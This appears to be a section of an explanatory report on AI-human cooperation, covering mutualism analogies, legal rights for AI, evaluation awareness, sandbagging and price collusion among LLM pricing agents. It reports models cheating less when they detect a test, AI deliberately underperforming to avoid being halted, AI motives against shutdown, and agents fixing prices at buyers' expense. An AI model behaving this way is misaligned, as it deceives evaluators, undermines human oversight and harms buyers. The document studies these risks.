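### Mitochondria and horses

Very unequal partners sometimes stay together. Mitochondria, which release energy in our cells, descend from bacteria and have long lived inside much larger hosts, and farm animals have lived with people for millennia. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last for one of two reasons.

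Sometimes the stronger partner still needs the weaker one, but that need can end. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the mitochondrion's essential work. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. In other cases the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction. Most mitochondrial genes have moved into the host's nucleus, which gave the host control, and people decide which farm animals breed. In a lasting partnership of this kind between humans and AI, humans could be the domesticated side.

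These cases show that a partnership can end when one side stops needing the other, and the fertilised clover suggests the same. They do not show that AI will stop needing people. Mohseni acknowledges assuming that AI will depend less on humans as it becomes more capable. Mohseni also assumes that AI will bargain harder and have less to fear from conflict, while humans will have more to fear. AI may keep depending on people if new tasks for them keep appearing.

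The paper's most demanding claim, that AI would have to be almost perfectly aligned, holds only if AI goals are insatiable, meaning that the value an AI gets from more resources keeps growing relative to what humans would get from them. About 42% of the combinations required near-perfect alignment under this premise, and none did without it.

### Would legal rights work better than threats?

A penalty deters only an agent that has something left to lose. If the hotel-price seller expects its owner to delete it on Friday, a ban that starts on Saturday won't deter it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply this to future AI systems that match humans and pursue goals of their own. Companies own their systems and would have good reason to shut down or reprogram any whose goals differ from their own. An AI that expects this gains little by behaving well to avoid a further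 penalty.

They argue that current law would leave humans and such systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other first. A right not to be shut down wouldn't help much, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI improved. Such a right would also benefit one side only at the other's expense.

Instead, they would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. No court could enforce a contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other, because a breach might leave nobody to sue. But an AI could sell a cure for a disease in return for computing power to use as it liked. Billions of smaller deals would follow, and each side would lose that future trade if it attacked. The rights would therefore give the AI future gains to lose, which make cooperation easier in a repeated prisoner's dilemma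 than in a single round.

Trade could continue even if AI became better than people at everything, because AI labour might be too valuable to spend on some tasks. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people would add something. To stay as well off as before AI, they would have to add more than the share of resources they need. Salib and Goldstein also leave out the most capable systems, which worry Mohseni most because they might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. So legal rights may well help while humans and AI depend on each other, but they can't make that dependence last.

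Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, also favours legal rights for AIs, partly because an AI that fears being shut down has a reason to hide its goals. In the discussion below the post, Barnett argues that humans might be safe even after losing most of their influence, because harming them would become easier but there would be less to gain. Hunter-gatherers rarely stand in the way of anyone's plans today, but people would have more reason to oppose them if they ran the world's governments.

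Wild animals are a less comforting comparison, since people clear forests without any hostility toward the animals there. Barnett replies that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements. AI systems might also want a norm that protects weaker agents, because stronger systems could overtake them too.

Mohseni agrees that an AI could leave humans alone if it could achieve its goals without taking anything from them. The mutualism would end, but humans would be no worse off than before AI. However, an AI could harm humans without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI goals can be satisfied, and neither side has evidence that settles it.

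A commenter on the post identified a weak point in Barnett's case. Human laws work partly because nearly all police officers and judges care about following norms. If almost every agent would break the rules whenever it benefited from doing so, the agents enforcing the rules would break them too. This is close to Mohseni's tipping point, and it applies to a marketplace as much as to a government.

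### Records built from tests

Capable agents can also avoid sanctions by behaving well only when they think they are being watched. Cleaner fish resist prawn more often when another client would see them eat it, and AI models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In Anthropic's own audits, 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

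*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models on a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative and comes from a quick experiment with one artificial task. But if a marketplace certified agents with an announced test like this one, an agent that cheats on a third of its jobs could appear to cheat on one in 14.

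Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The models' guesses about what a tester wanted therefore seem to matter more than whether they noticed the test.

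Some rules even give an honest agent a reason to do badly. Suppose regulators would halt any AI that proved highly capable, and continuing to run is worth 10 points to it. If evaluators detect deliberate failure 30% of the time, failing on purpose is worth up to 7 points on average, so the AI gains by doing it whenever the effort takes away fewer points than that. In Mohseni's model, aligned and misaligned systems then both hide what they can do, as long as highly capable systems are not too common. Evaluators therefore can't conclude that an AI is weak because it scored poorly, or that it is misaligned because it hid its ability. For this reason, Mohseni advises against halting an AI based on capability alone.

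A buyer has a simpler remedy than a regulator because it can use ordinary orders as tests. If the buyer chooses which deliveries to check only after they arrive, the seller cannot tell in advance which ones will be checked. An agent that suspects every order is a test has a reason to be honest on all of them. This works only if the check would reveal a fault.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

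Cooperation has mostly been the desired outcome so far, but it is the wrong one when sellers cooperate to keep prices high. Suppose two agents sell sets of hotel prices to 100 buyers a day. Each set costs a seller 1 cent to prepare, and buyers choose the cheaper seller or divide equally if the prices match. The table shows each seller's daily earnings when both can charge either 6 or 8 cents a set.

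| Prices charged | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 8 cents | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| First charges 6, second charges 8 | $5.00 | $0 |
| Both charge 6 cents | $2.50 | $2.50 |

The sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and charging 8 cents is the cooperative move. A seller who undercuts earns an extra $1.50 on the first day, but if the other seller responds by charging 6 cents from then on, the undercutter loses $1 on every later day. When the chance of another day is at least 60%, a seller has nothing to gain by undercutting, and the buyers keep paying $2 a day more than they would at the lower price.

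Repeated dealings deter cheating among colluding sellers as they do in honest trade, except that the "cheat" is now the seller who offers buyers a better price. A contract could also support collusion by fining whoever charges less, and a public record of prices would let each seller see when its rival had undercut it. *CoopEval* counts it as cooperation when both sellers in the traveler's dilemma name the highest price, because the game has no buyers.

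Language models do settle on high prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents set prices repeatedly. Some were told to value future profits (the "patient" agents), while others cared mostly about the present. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level, where no seller could gain in a single round by changing only its own price.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
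|---|---|
| Two patient agents | about 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | about 10% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Patient agents often explained their prices as a way to avoid a destructive price war. Adding a third seller didn't protect buyers, although groups of three took longer to settle on a price. With five sellers, the effect almost disappeared.

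Agents can collude without being told to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with two versions of the instructions, neither of which mentioned coordination or retaliation. One version stressed long-run profit, and the other pointed out that lower prices can increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher under the first, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. The point about lower prices gave the agents no new information, so the wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to. An owner who asks an agent to think about long-term profit may therefore unintentionally cause it to fix prices.

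Communication helped some models cooperate in public goods games, but it also helps sellers collude. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) simulated a market where buyers and sellers both named prices, and sellers colluded more when they could message one another. GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oversight by a regulator could reduce collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure could still coordinate prices. Collusion often didn't pay, since sellers that colluded more frequently earned less overall. Buyers can't rely on this for protection, because they may pay too much before sellers learn that collusion is unprofitable.

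Repeat orders and records of conduct make collusion stable, but honest trade depends on them too, so a marketplace can't simply remove them. It can instead limit what each agent sees and whom it can message. For example, it could show buyers a seller's delivery record but hide the price of each sale from rival sellers, and it could block private messages between competitors while still letting buyers ask questions.

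Variety among sellers also helps prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, language models and Q-learning agents could not sustain high prices together. A market full of copies of the same agent may therefore make it easier for sellers to agree on a price, and it also leaves cheated buyers with little choice.
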